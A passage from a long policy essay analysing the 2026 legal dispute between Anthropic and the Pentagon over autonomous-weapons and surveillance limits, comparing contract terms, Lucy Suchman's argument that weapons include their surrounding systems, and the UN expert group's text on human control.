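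The appeals court took that narrower fear seriously because Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. The majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble.

This reasoning is too broad because it fits every AI supplier. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety software that runs alongside its models, so it too could block a function the Pentagon wants. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

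On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

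For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but it can't enforce the wider ban on doing business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Lin's final order as permanently blocking the punitive measures while leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

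It is less clear what happened to the July 2025 agreement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March notice. But government lawyers later told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Parts of the government also still wanted to work with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed collaborating on its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

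Neither court had to decide how much a person must do before an attack. The contracts come closer to that question.

### What the clauses permit

Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He supports partly autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine". His objection therefore doesn't cover lock-on drones, which finish an attack on a target the operator picked.

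OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a "red line" against any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause on the same page is weaker. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bans using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

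The table applies the terms to the search for rocket launchers among farm trucks. The middle column assumes a contract with "any lawful use" wording and nothing else.

| Use of the model | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise reports about a barn | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rank trucks for attack, with an officer approving each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
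| Guide a drone that asks a person before each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed by the clause, but OpenAI will not install its model on the drone |
| Run a weapon that fires unless a supervisor stops it | Unclear | Allowed if lawful | Allowed unless a rule requires human control |
| Run a munition that searches a district and strikes by itself | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful | Allowed by the clause unless a rule requires human control, but OpenAI will not install its model on the munition |

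All three sets of terms allow target nomination. Anthropic's differ from the others only towards the bottom of the table, and even there the boundary is uncertain. A supervisor who can abort an attack is not "entirely" out of the loop, but makes little difference if the weapon selects a target and fires faster than anyone can react. The court records describe the prohibition only as one on lethal autonomous warfare, which doesn't settle whether it covers weapons with this kind of supervision.

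OpenAI's clause also forbids the model to take over other "high-stakes decisions" that existing rules reserve for a human decision-maker. If the rules of engagement require a commander to approve a strike, the model can't approve it, but it can prepare everything the commander sees. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name, as one of Yuval Abraham's sources described doing in Gaza, would still be the one approving the strike.

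The contracts differ more in how anyone would discover a breach. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract, and it could not see how the military used Claude. OpenAI says that it runs its model only in the cloud, updates its own classifiers (software that flags prohibited uses) and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI's wording is looser than Anthropic's, but if those arrangements work as described, OpenAI is more likely to notice a breach.

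OpenAI argues that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the "edge", that is, on the weapon or other equipment in the field. This is persuasive for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming, but less so for a weapon with a working link, since a model in a data centre could choose a truck as the target and send its coordinates to a missile. Cloud deployment also offers no protection against careless target nomination, which takes place largely at headquarters.

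### What OpenAI's reference to existing policy adds

OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on what law and Pentagon policy already require. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each engagement, so the ban may prohibit very little. As far as the human role is concerned, a munition that has passed the directive's senior review could search the district for launchers without violating the ban.

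The contract gives OpenAI more than the phrase "any lawful use" would alone. The directive is departmental policy, not a statute, so a use could violate it and still be lawful. Because the contract mentions policy, OpenAI can argue that such a violation is also a breach, and it says it could terminate the agreement in response. The value of the weapons clause's final sentence is less clear, since it cites the directive's existing requirement to test AI in weapons under realistic conditions.

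The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and OpenAI also says that its systems must stay within today's standards even if the government later relaxes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) dispute this in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They read "lawful" and "applicable law" as referring to the law at the time of use. Parties who want to fix the law at the date of signing normally write an explicit "freezing clause", and the published text has none. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships, said online, in reply to a question, that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing.

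Howard and Versweyveld support their reading with a century and a half of Supreme Court cases. In one, a railway settled an injury claim in 1871 by giving a couple free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court let the railway stop honouring the couple's passes. In another, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to follow "all applicable" rules, and the Court held that this included rules written later.

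These cases support their argument less than they suggest. The railway could not keep its promise without breaking the new law. If the Pentagon relaxed its directive, however, it could still keep a stricter promise to OpenAI without breaking any law. As a customer, the government can agree not to use a product in a certain way without giving up its power to legislate.

Their more damaging point is that the date appears only in the clause's sentence about testing. The ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told them that the department can change its own policies whenever it wants. Even if OpenAI is right that the clause freezes the directive, the directive does not define "appropriate."

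OpenAI's surveillance terms suggest that a contract can do more than repeat policy. On 2 March the company added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. Amodei had complained that the government can legally buy such data without a warrant. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave room for argument, but the Pentagon appears to have accepted a limit on something the law allows, within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on such limits. OpenAI did not publish an equally specific clause on weapons.

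### Who should set the limit?

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons rests mainly on reliability. Amodei wrote that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but says it did not accept. In a January email to Michael, he said the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and did not want to second-guess military operations.

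This is a good reason for a supplier to refuse. An engineer who knew that software for finding launchers had learned to react to earth banks would be right not to sell it for that purpose. The Pentagon's tests might catch the fault, but the people who trained the model may know where to look. The argument is temporary, though, because it weakens with each improvement in the models. Anthropic's refusal on domestic surveillance would last longer, because Amodei considers the practice incompatible with democratic values however well the software works.

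The models' unreliability also became an argument against Anthropic. At the appeals court's May hearing on whether the Pentagon could treat Claude as a supply risk, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But if the model is too unpredictable to trust on a military network, that would also support Anthropic's point that it should not run a weapon alone.

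The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Voters can't remove the head of a technology company as they can a president, and a military can't easily follow a different set of moral rules for each supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that officers face uncertainty when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

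Michael gave one concrete example in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, this was a bad arrangement for a military, because an officer with a minute to stop an incoming missile doesn't have time to call Anthropic. A written exemption for missile defence would have met the need without giving Anthropic a say in any particular operation.

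The principle justifies the Pentagon finding another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help with. Declining to sell a product for one purpose is different from commanding an army, especially when, as Hegseth said, other companies are willing to sell. The principle is a weaker justification for trying to cut Anthropic off from private customers that have military contracts. Lin held that no law authorized that ban.

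If the people's representatives should set the limits, Congress has at least as good a claim as a defense secretary. It could publicly pass a law that binds every supplier and every later administration. The rule for a particular system may now depend on which company's model the Pentagon bought and how hard its lawyers bargained. Amodei has complained that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, which is in effect also a criticism of Congress.

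Congress has required human decisions before, in its 1987 rule for ballistic missile defence. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, it also declared that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons more generally, it has asked for information. The 2024 act requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress should therefore find out if the Pentagon loosens the policy that OpenAI's clause depends on, but these reporting rules don't prevent the Pentagon from loosening it.

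The five-second minimum that the policy group ARI proposed to Congress would go further by setting a legal standard for human decisions, though a low one. A statute can also have as little substance as a contract. The 1987 law, for example, does not define "affirmative human decision". A useful law would have to specify what the person must know and be able to refuse, and cover headquarters software as well as weapons.

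### Is the red line in the right place?

Anthropic's limit does not apply to that software. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, an April 2026 post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, Villar objected that drawing the line at full autonomy treats the mere presence of a person as the main safeguard.

Villar starts from the law of armed conflict, which requires people to judge a target in its particular context. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only while doing so, so someone has to check what the civilian is doing at the time. An autonomous weapon undermines this judgement because people make it in general terms before launch. Villar thinks decision-support software can undermine it just as badly. The software picks out features it has found statistically useful, which may not be the ones that matter in law, and combines them into a target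 that looks ready to strike. An officer who sees only the result lacks the context to judge it, and the officer's approval then makes the attack look more careful to the public than it was.

This correctly describes what Anthropic permits. An army could use Claude to propose a thousand targets a day, give an officer seconds to approve each, and stay within the company's terms. The reliability argument should concern Anthropic here too. If Claude makes too many mistakes to choose a target on its own, it will also make mistakes when it drafts a target list, and someone must have the time and evidence to find them.

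The best reply is that decision support need not have the effect Villar describes. Villar concedes that people can still assess information for themselves when software merely presents it. Much of what a language model does for a headquarters, such as translating an intercept or finding last week's photograph of the barn, could be merely presenting information. The distinction is not always clear, because a summary can shape a decision by what it omits.

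Villar also goes too far in concluding that officers who work from machine-made target profiles cannot exercise due care. Some Israeli units reportedly waited for a man to talk about his militant role before confirming him as a target, which gave them context that Lavender had not supplied. Whether an officer's approval is meaningful depends on the evidence, the time and the freedom to refuse, and an army can improve all three while a person is still involved. If a munition searches for targets alone and out of contact, the army can improve only the planning. This is a sound reason to draw a separate line at full autonomy, even if that should not be the only line.

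A supplier would not know whether an officer had spent ten minutes or ten seconds on a file, so Anthropic could also argue that it is badly placed to police decision support. But its ban on autonomous weapons, which it enforced by contract alone, is equally hard to police. A contract could require the military to log how long reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one, and to show the totals to an inspector with the right clearance. This would give the supplier no say over any particular strike. None of the published terms requires such a log.

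## Lucy Suchman's argument that a weapon includes the system around it

Anthropic refused to let its model run fully autonomous weapons but was willing to let it help rank targets. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies the anthropology of technology, doubts that a supplier can separate weapons from the rest of warfighting in this way. She made this point in January 2024 about a rule OpenAI had just rewritten.

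Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare", among other activities, for their high risk of physical harm. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the new version told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned military work in general. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that armed forces still could not use the technology to develop weapons or injure people, but declined to say whether the new rule covered all military use. Felix added that the company wanted to pursue some "national security use cases", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on machine learning safety, noted that the new wording emphasised legality, and that much military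 work is legal. Two years later the Pentagon was demanding that all its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use".

Suchman told The Intercept that the change might leave OpenAI free to support "operational infrastructures" as long as nobody counted this as weapons development. She said it "would be disingenuous" to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while claiming no part in "the development or use of weapons". She said such a claim removes the weapon from the "sociotechnical system" it belongs to, which includes command and control. A sociotechnical system is a set of people, machines and procedures that work together.

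Suchman was criticising the honesty of a claim that OpenAI might make, not saying that everyone who works for an army builds weapons. She also said "development or use", and a company that sells targeting software can hardly deny that its product helps people use weapons, even if it never develops one.

### The argument in five steps

Suchman had been thinking about this for decades. She spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, and in 1983 she helped to found a group of computer professionals who were worried about the growing role of computers in controlling nuclear weapons. Her academic papers contain most of the reasoning behind the remark, which goes roughly like this:

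1. What people and machines can do in war depends on how they are connected, so we should examine the whole weapon system, including its operators, sensors and software.
2. A lawful attack requires someone to judge a particular person or object in its surroundings, and no rule written in advance can fully specify that judgement.
3. A weapon that hits what its operators aim at may still hit the wrong thing, because other parts of the system determine what they aim at.
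4. Platforms that collect data, classify it and present targets therefore help to determine whom a weapon kills.
5. A company that supplies such a platform therefore takes part in the use of weapons, even if it makes none.

### People and machines as one system

In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) set out to widen the "unit of analysis" in debates about autonomous weapons. They traced the idea of autonomy from early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, to robots that learn. They concluded that a particular arrangement of people and technology makes autonomy possible, and that neither a person nor a device has it alone. Suchman summarises this conclusion in "Il/legal War", her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

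The Tornado shootdown illustrates the idea. The same lieutenant with the same missile might have held fire if the battery had had a working data link. An investigator who examined only the missile or only the officer would have missed most of the causes that the British board of inquiry found.

Suchman asks whether each arrangement of people and machines leaves people able to take responsibility and answer for what happens. This is her response to the worry that nobody in particular is responsible when people and machines act together. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can settle who answers for an autonomous weapon. This argument works better for officers than for software companies, which are outside the chain of command. But it supports the point that people can share in an action without being equally responsible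 for it.

### Judgement that rules cannot specify

In April 2016 Suchman gave a briefing paper, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), to the same UN talks as Roff and Moyes. She discussed only weapons that select people, or vehicles and buildings with people in them, as targets. She excluded defences against uncrewed devices that give off unambiguous signals, so her argument doesn't apply to a Patriot firing at a ballistic missile.

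Suchman began with how people follow rules. A military order does not describe every situation in which it applies, so soldiers must work out whether the situation in front of them is the kind the order was meant to cover. Suchman calls this "strategic vagueness" and considers it a strength, because it lets a general rule work in circumstances that nobody foresaw. A machine's designers must specify the conditions for action in advance, but the law does not define "civilian" in a way they can use. Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Convention appeals to "common sense".

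Suchman also used a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, when he criticised the American plan for a missile shield. Engineers can test whether software meets its specification, but they can find out whether the specification suits the real world only by trying the system repeatedly in realistic conditions or learning from its use. The Patriot's software, for example, seems to have correctly applied a flawed missile profile to the Tornado.

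Suchman concluded that distinction is at best an unsolved problem for machines, and in her view an unsolvable one, and that states should prohibit these weapons. This conclusion holds up less well today than the reasoning behind it. She relied partly on the lack of evidence in 2016 that machines were getting better at understanding situations, and they have since become far better at interpreting images and text. Software that learns from examples also doesn't need a programmer to define what a civilian is.

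Suchman had anticipated the point about learning, and replied that such software still depends on data in a specified format. She gave a better answer to Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*. People can label thousands of pictures of cats and dogs without explaining how they tell them apart, because those categories are stable in a way that "combatant" and "terrorist" are not. Lavender reportedly learned from a list of "known" militants that included civil defence workers. More capable software would have learned the same mistake, but so would a human analyst who trusted the list. The evidence shows that a person's legal status often depends on facts that no camera can record, which is a problem for people as well as machines. Step 2 depends only on the weaker claim that somebody has to judge each target in its surroundings.

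Her 2025 chapter adds a scale of human control by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The table gives an example of each level:

| Level | Division of work | Example | Enough for meaningful control, according to Sharkey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A pilot finds a truck on video and steers a drone into it | Yes, at a minimum |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | An officer picks three trucks from twelve on a screen | Possibly |
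| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | An officer approves a name from Lavender | No |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | A Patriot in automatic mode | No |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks | A munition searches a district alone | No |

This is much stricter than Anthropic's red line, which allows everything down to level 3. But like the phrase "in the loop", the scale shows only where the person comes in the sequence, whereas Suchman's own first step is to look at the whole arrangement.

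### Accurate weapons and accurate targets

The third step comes from Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, a 2020 article about Project Maven that builds on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles. For those missiles, accuracy meant hitting a known military base thousands of miles away. Suchman argues that American officials kept talking about accuracy during the drone campaigns, when the hard part was identifying the people below. A precise weapon does not help with that. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested that no earlier weapon had been better for distinguishing an al-Qaeda terrorist from an innocent civilian.

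Suchman sets this claim against figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on American strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015:

| Category | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-value targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Civilians | 534 | 16% |
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other | 2,565 | 77% |
| Total | 3,341 | 100% |

The figures show that Brennan's claim was very hard to support, since the status of three quarters of the dead was unknown. They don't show that most of the dead were civilians, because the "other" category could include many ordinary fighters. Suchman was careless about this when she told Hendrix that identified "bad guys" made up around 2% of the dead, which appears to be the share of high-value targets alone. The school in Minab is a clearer example of her point, because the missile apparently struck the building that someone had chosen.

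Suchman then examines one method behind such choices, activity-based intelligence, which looks for unusual patterns of movement in drone video when friends and enemies look alike. She objects that it substitutes movement for activity because movement is what software can detect. For example, a camera can record a truck leaving a barn at three in the morning, but not whether the driver is going to market.

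She also asks what would make a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from a 2017 account of Maven, and which 38 categories people used to label 150,000 images for training the software. Identifying a pickup truck as ISIS's is a large part of identifying it as a target. If the software used a label like that, the people who labelled the training images had already made part of the decision about distinction, perhaps years before any strike. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the Pentagon says Maven's exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers all 5,000 documents on Google's part in the project.

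In May 2018 Suchman and other academics published an open letter supporting the Google employees who opposed Maven. By her account, they argued that automating more of the drone programme could only worsen an operation that was already highly problematic, and arguably illegal and immoral. This argument was narrower than the employees' position that Google should stay out of the business of war, because it depended on what American drones were doing at the time. A person who thought the strikes lawful could accept all five steps and still work on Maven in good conscience. Suchman's argument establishes that the work is part of using weapons, but whether the work is wrong depends on how the army uses them.

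### Control over the decision to go to war

In the 2025 chapter, Suchman thinks the call for meaningful human control is vital but leaves unchallenged the assumption that armies can wage war rationally and under control. She wants to extend the call to include democratic control over whether a country fights at all. She writes that the relevant humans include "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted".

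Her main example is the invasion of Iraq. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked a memo in which America's National Security Agency asked the British to help monitor the private communications of UN delegates, in order to win support for a resolution authorising the war. *The Observer* published the story on 2 March, but the invasion went ahead despite enormous protests around the world. Prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act and dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court. Even if officers had carefully verified every target in Iraq, the public would have had no control over the war itself. Suchman suggests that meaningful control might include refusing to deploy a weapon when a war is illegal.

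This is a good argument for democratic control, but I doubt that "meaningful human control" is the right name for it. The law of armed conflict imposes the same duties on both sides, whoever started the war, so even soldiers in an unlawful war must spare civilians. If the phrase covered parliamentary decisions as well as targeting decisions, a government might cite a vote for war as evidence of human control over its strikes. Democratic control over going to war and human control over strikes are easier to enforce as separate demands.

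Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, also want the public to set the limits. They argue that the public should outlaw the military uses of AI it finds unacceptable, because neither the Pentagon nor companies like Anthropic can be relied on to act in the public's interest. Suchman puts more hope in people who refuse to take part, such as Gun or Google's engineers. A legislature is unlikely to pass these laws in time while it supports a war.

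### Military money for basic research

University research is a harder test of the argument, because it may be decades away from any weapon. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the calls for proposals through which the Pentagon offers money to academics. They downloaded 46,175 calls from late 2007 to late 2023 from a public database of government grants, of which 9,292 came from the Pentagon. They kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format.

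Widder and colleagues made the documents searchable and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters so they could follow a programme from year to year. They used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics, then chose documents to read closely. They describe their results as indicative and did not try to measure how common anything was.

They found that calls for "basic" research, which supposedly has no specific application, often mentioned military uses. A 2024 fellowship invited "blue sky" ideas but required them to be relevant to long-term national security. An Army call for work on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, suggested the results could support artillery targeting.

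The researchers also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a call praises a technique, then names a weakness that more research could fix. In 2017 and 2018, calls cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and several prohibited it. From about 2020, calls presented AI as inevitable while still listing serious weaknesses. This pattern is less suspicious than the paper implies, because almost every research grant aims to solve a problem that earlier work left open. It is more telling that the calls so often defined the problem by what an army would need.

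In a final group of 101 DARPA search results, dated 2010 to 2023, Widder and colleagues concentrated on calls that mentioned both AI and the battlefield. One call, from 2010, was for a camera that could recognise and predict actions. In its example, a boy carrying a box walks towards a soldier, and the system predicts that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might take the boy for a threat and shoot him. This is an example of Suchman's second step, because the boy's movements would be the same whether he was handing over the box or posing a threat.

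The study shows what the Pentagon hoped to get from the research, but it did not examine which projects won money or what came of them. It also concerns a small part of the budget. Basic and applied research together received less than 10% of the Pentagon's spending on research and development in 2022, and basic research received only about a third as much as applied. The study is better evidence of what applicants know. A scientist who applies for the lidar grant has read that the results might help to aim artillery, and can't later claim not to have known. Gururaja acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work, though not this paper, which suggests how hard such funding is for an AI researcher at an American university to avoid.

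### How far does "part of the system" reach?

The argument is weakest in moving from "part of the system" to "takes part in using weapons". A company that makes tyres for a convoy's trucks does not run the convoy. Armies also need fuel, food, payroll software and weather forecasts. If supplying any of these counts as using weapons, perhaps paying taxes does too, and the charge is no longer specific to OpenAI.

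Suchman's remark concerned platforms for warfighting and mentioned command and control, so it does not go that far. The Intercept went further, arguing that even nonviolent uses such as processing procurement orders would aid "an institution whose main purpose is lethality". That is true, and it is a reason to avoid working for an army at all, but it does not show that a procurement clerk uses weapons.

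I would draw the line with two questions. Does the contribution affect what an army attacks? And did the supplier build or adapt it for that purpose, or at least know about the use? Here is how they apply to a strike on a truck that may be a rocket launcher:

| Contribution | Connection to the strike | Part of using the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that labels the truck a launcher | Proposes the target | Yes |
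| A language model that the supplier adapted to summarise target files | Shapes what the approving officer knows | Yes |
| A map of nearby homes, made for a targeting display | Shapes the estimate of civilian harm | Yes, though it may prevent the strike |
| A road map that anyone can buy | An officer happens to consult it | No |
| Software that schedules fuel for the drone base | Makes strikes possible, but has no role in choosing them | No, though it supports the war |
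| Basic research on lidar | May improve a sensor many years later | No, unless the researcher goes on to adapt it |

So Suchman's argument covers only some maps and leaves out most logistics and basic research. It applies more easily to the use of weapons than to their development. The company that supplies the language model in the second row takes part in using weapons, but it develops one only if the targeting platform counts as a weapon. Directive 3000.09 and General Donahue differ on whether it does.

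Some military planners think about weapons much as Suchman does. In a 2019 call that Widder and colleagues quote, DARPA proposed spreading the steps of the kill chain across many crewed and uncrewed platforms. It defined lethality as "the ability to deliver a desired effect at will", whichever systems were involved. A supplier to such a network would struggle to argue that only the part carrying the explosive is a weapon.

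Definitions based on a single component can also become absurd. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, distinguishes weapons research from other military research. It did not count an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as weapons research because the university had not built any weapons onto it. If everyone involved expected Crusher to carry a gun, it makes little moral difference who attached the gun, though the vehicle might have carried only supplies.

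Critics have made similar points about Anthropic. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, told Scientific American that systems like Lavender have "automated, essentially, the targeting element" even though they fall outside strict definitions of autonomous weapons. A critic in Small Wars Journal called it incoherent for the company to support the campaign against Iran but refuse autonomous targeting. That criticism goes too far, because a company can admit that it takes part in using weapons and still refuse the uses it considers most dangerous. On Suchman's argument, it would be dishonest only if it denied taking part.

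The responsibility of the officer who approves a strike does not cancel the supplier's, just as a driver's carelessness does not excuse a mechanic who knowingly fitted bad brakes. Defenders of the suppliers might reply that the responsibility stays with the army. Wood argues that people can use AI systems as extensions of their own will and so keep both control and responsibility. This may well be right about the officer, but it does not clear the supplier.

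### Criticism of one system may not fit another

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to talking about "AI" in war at all. They sort military systems by their distance from the fighting: decision support (including processing intelligence and nominating targets), weapons (drones that finish an attack alone, weapons that are autonomous throughout, and swarms), logistics and mission planning, and office work. They argue that each type has its own problems, so a criticism of one will not always apply to another. For example, automation bias in target nomination is not a reason to ban software that orders spare parts.

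Suchman agrees with them about the word "AI". She told Hendrix that it is largely a marketing term, and that when reporters asked the head of the Pentagon's AI centre for examples, he mentioned the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. A bad film recommendation harms nobody. But the objection to the word also counts against some of her own claims. In the 2020 article she wrote that automating the analysis of drone data "can only" make indiscriminate targeting worse. That is too sweeping, because such automation could include software for spotting children near a target.

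Suchman's side has a good answer, part of which is in the paper by Wood and colleagues. They admit that people can seldom judge from a system alone whether its use is acceptable, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. This is close to Suchman's idea of looking at the whole arrangement. They also describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, a single platform that analyses satellite images, reads intercepted messages, sends alerts and answers questions in plain English. A company that supplies only the question-answering part could say it makes a text tool. But if an officer uses it to ask which trucks near the barn look like launchers, the tool has become part of target nomination. Distinguishing between types of system is useful as long as we classify them by how people use them rather than by what the supplier calls them.

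### Sparing civilians and leaving the work to others

Even if targeting software is part of a weapon, it might save lives. Suchman's third step supports this reply. If the main danger is choosing the wrong target, software that detected playground markings at the Minab site could have done more good than a more precise missile. A company might therefore have a strong moral reason to help.

Suchman told Hendrix that illegal operations shouldn't continue just because they kill fewer people than carpet bombing would. She is right, but this doesn't answer someone who wants to make a lawful strike safer. She argues more persuasively that automation speeds up war and leaves less time for second thoughts, and that officials then cite the speed as a reason to automate more. An army can use the time that software saves to attack more targets instead of checking each one, so a supplier that justifies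 its work as protecting civilians should ask for evidence that the army is checking each target.

The last reply is that refusing achieves nothing because somebody else will do the work. Maven's history partly supports this. Suchman reports that after Google left, the project went to Anduril, a weapons company, and to Palantir. OpenAI also signed its agreement with the Pentagon the same day the government cut off Anthropic.

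Suchman told Hendrix that the Google protest also shook the Pentagon and led to a wave of ethics guidelines, including Google's own and a set that an advisory board drew up for the military. These effects were real but limited, since Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025 and Maven kept growing. She also argues that talk of an arms race is self-fulfilling, because it makes each new investment seem necessary and keeps people from asking how rivals might slow down together. This is a good reason for governments to negotiate, but it is less useful to an engineer deciding whether to resign, who can't negotiate with China.

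People continue to protest anyway. A photograph in Klare (2026), *AI Goes to War*, shows signs with pictures of robot dogs that activists put up on the National Mall in Washington on 6 March 2026 to oppose OpenAI's agreement. It is uncertain whether they can change what the Pentagon buys. But Suchman's original charge was about honesty, so it is not affected by the fact that another company would supply the software. A company may have good reasons to sell a targeting platform, but it should defend them as reasons for helping an army use its weapons.

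## The United Nations text on human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The treaty restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the members told their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to write the contents of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. One version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dates from 18 December 2025.

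The last session began on 31 August 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch warned delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. On the final evening he stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for letting a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September.

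The table compares the December text with the outcome. The right-hand column relies on the chair's explanations to delegates, the ICRC's comments on the July draft and Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted report.

| Subject | December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening | Systems that are "capable of" this, with an exemption where people have chosen a specific target or group of targets |
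| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that control must uphold | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict, as the chair puts it, or only IHL, as Human Rights Watch puts it |
| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures apply to design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
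| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully | Removed |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that its limitations and effects "are understood" | Its use and effects "can be understood" |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | Added in 2026, then removed |
| Kinds of target | States should restrict use to "military objects" | Restriction gone by the July draft |

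### Which weapons the text covers

Under the December text, weapons and the technology that works with them count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if this "functionally integrated combination" can identify, select and engage targets by itself. A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its user only wants to destroy objects. The definition therefore covers the Harpy, which finds and attacks radars. An earlier draft, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes, tied "lethal" to the capacity to kill a person, but it also covered weapons used only against objects.

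The definition in paragraph 25 of the final report uses the words "is capable of". According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained a few hours before the adoption that the group understood these words to refer to what a system can do, not to its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. Delegations had proposed tests based on function or purpose, but the group did not adopt them.

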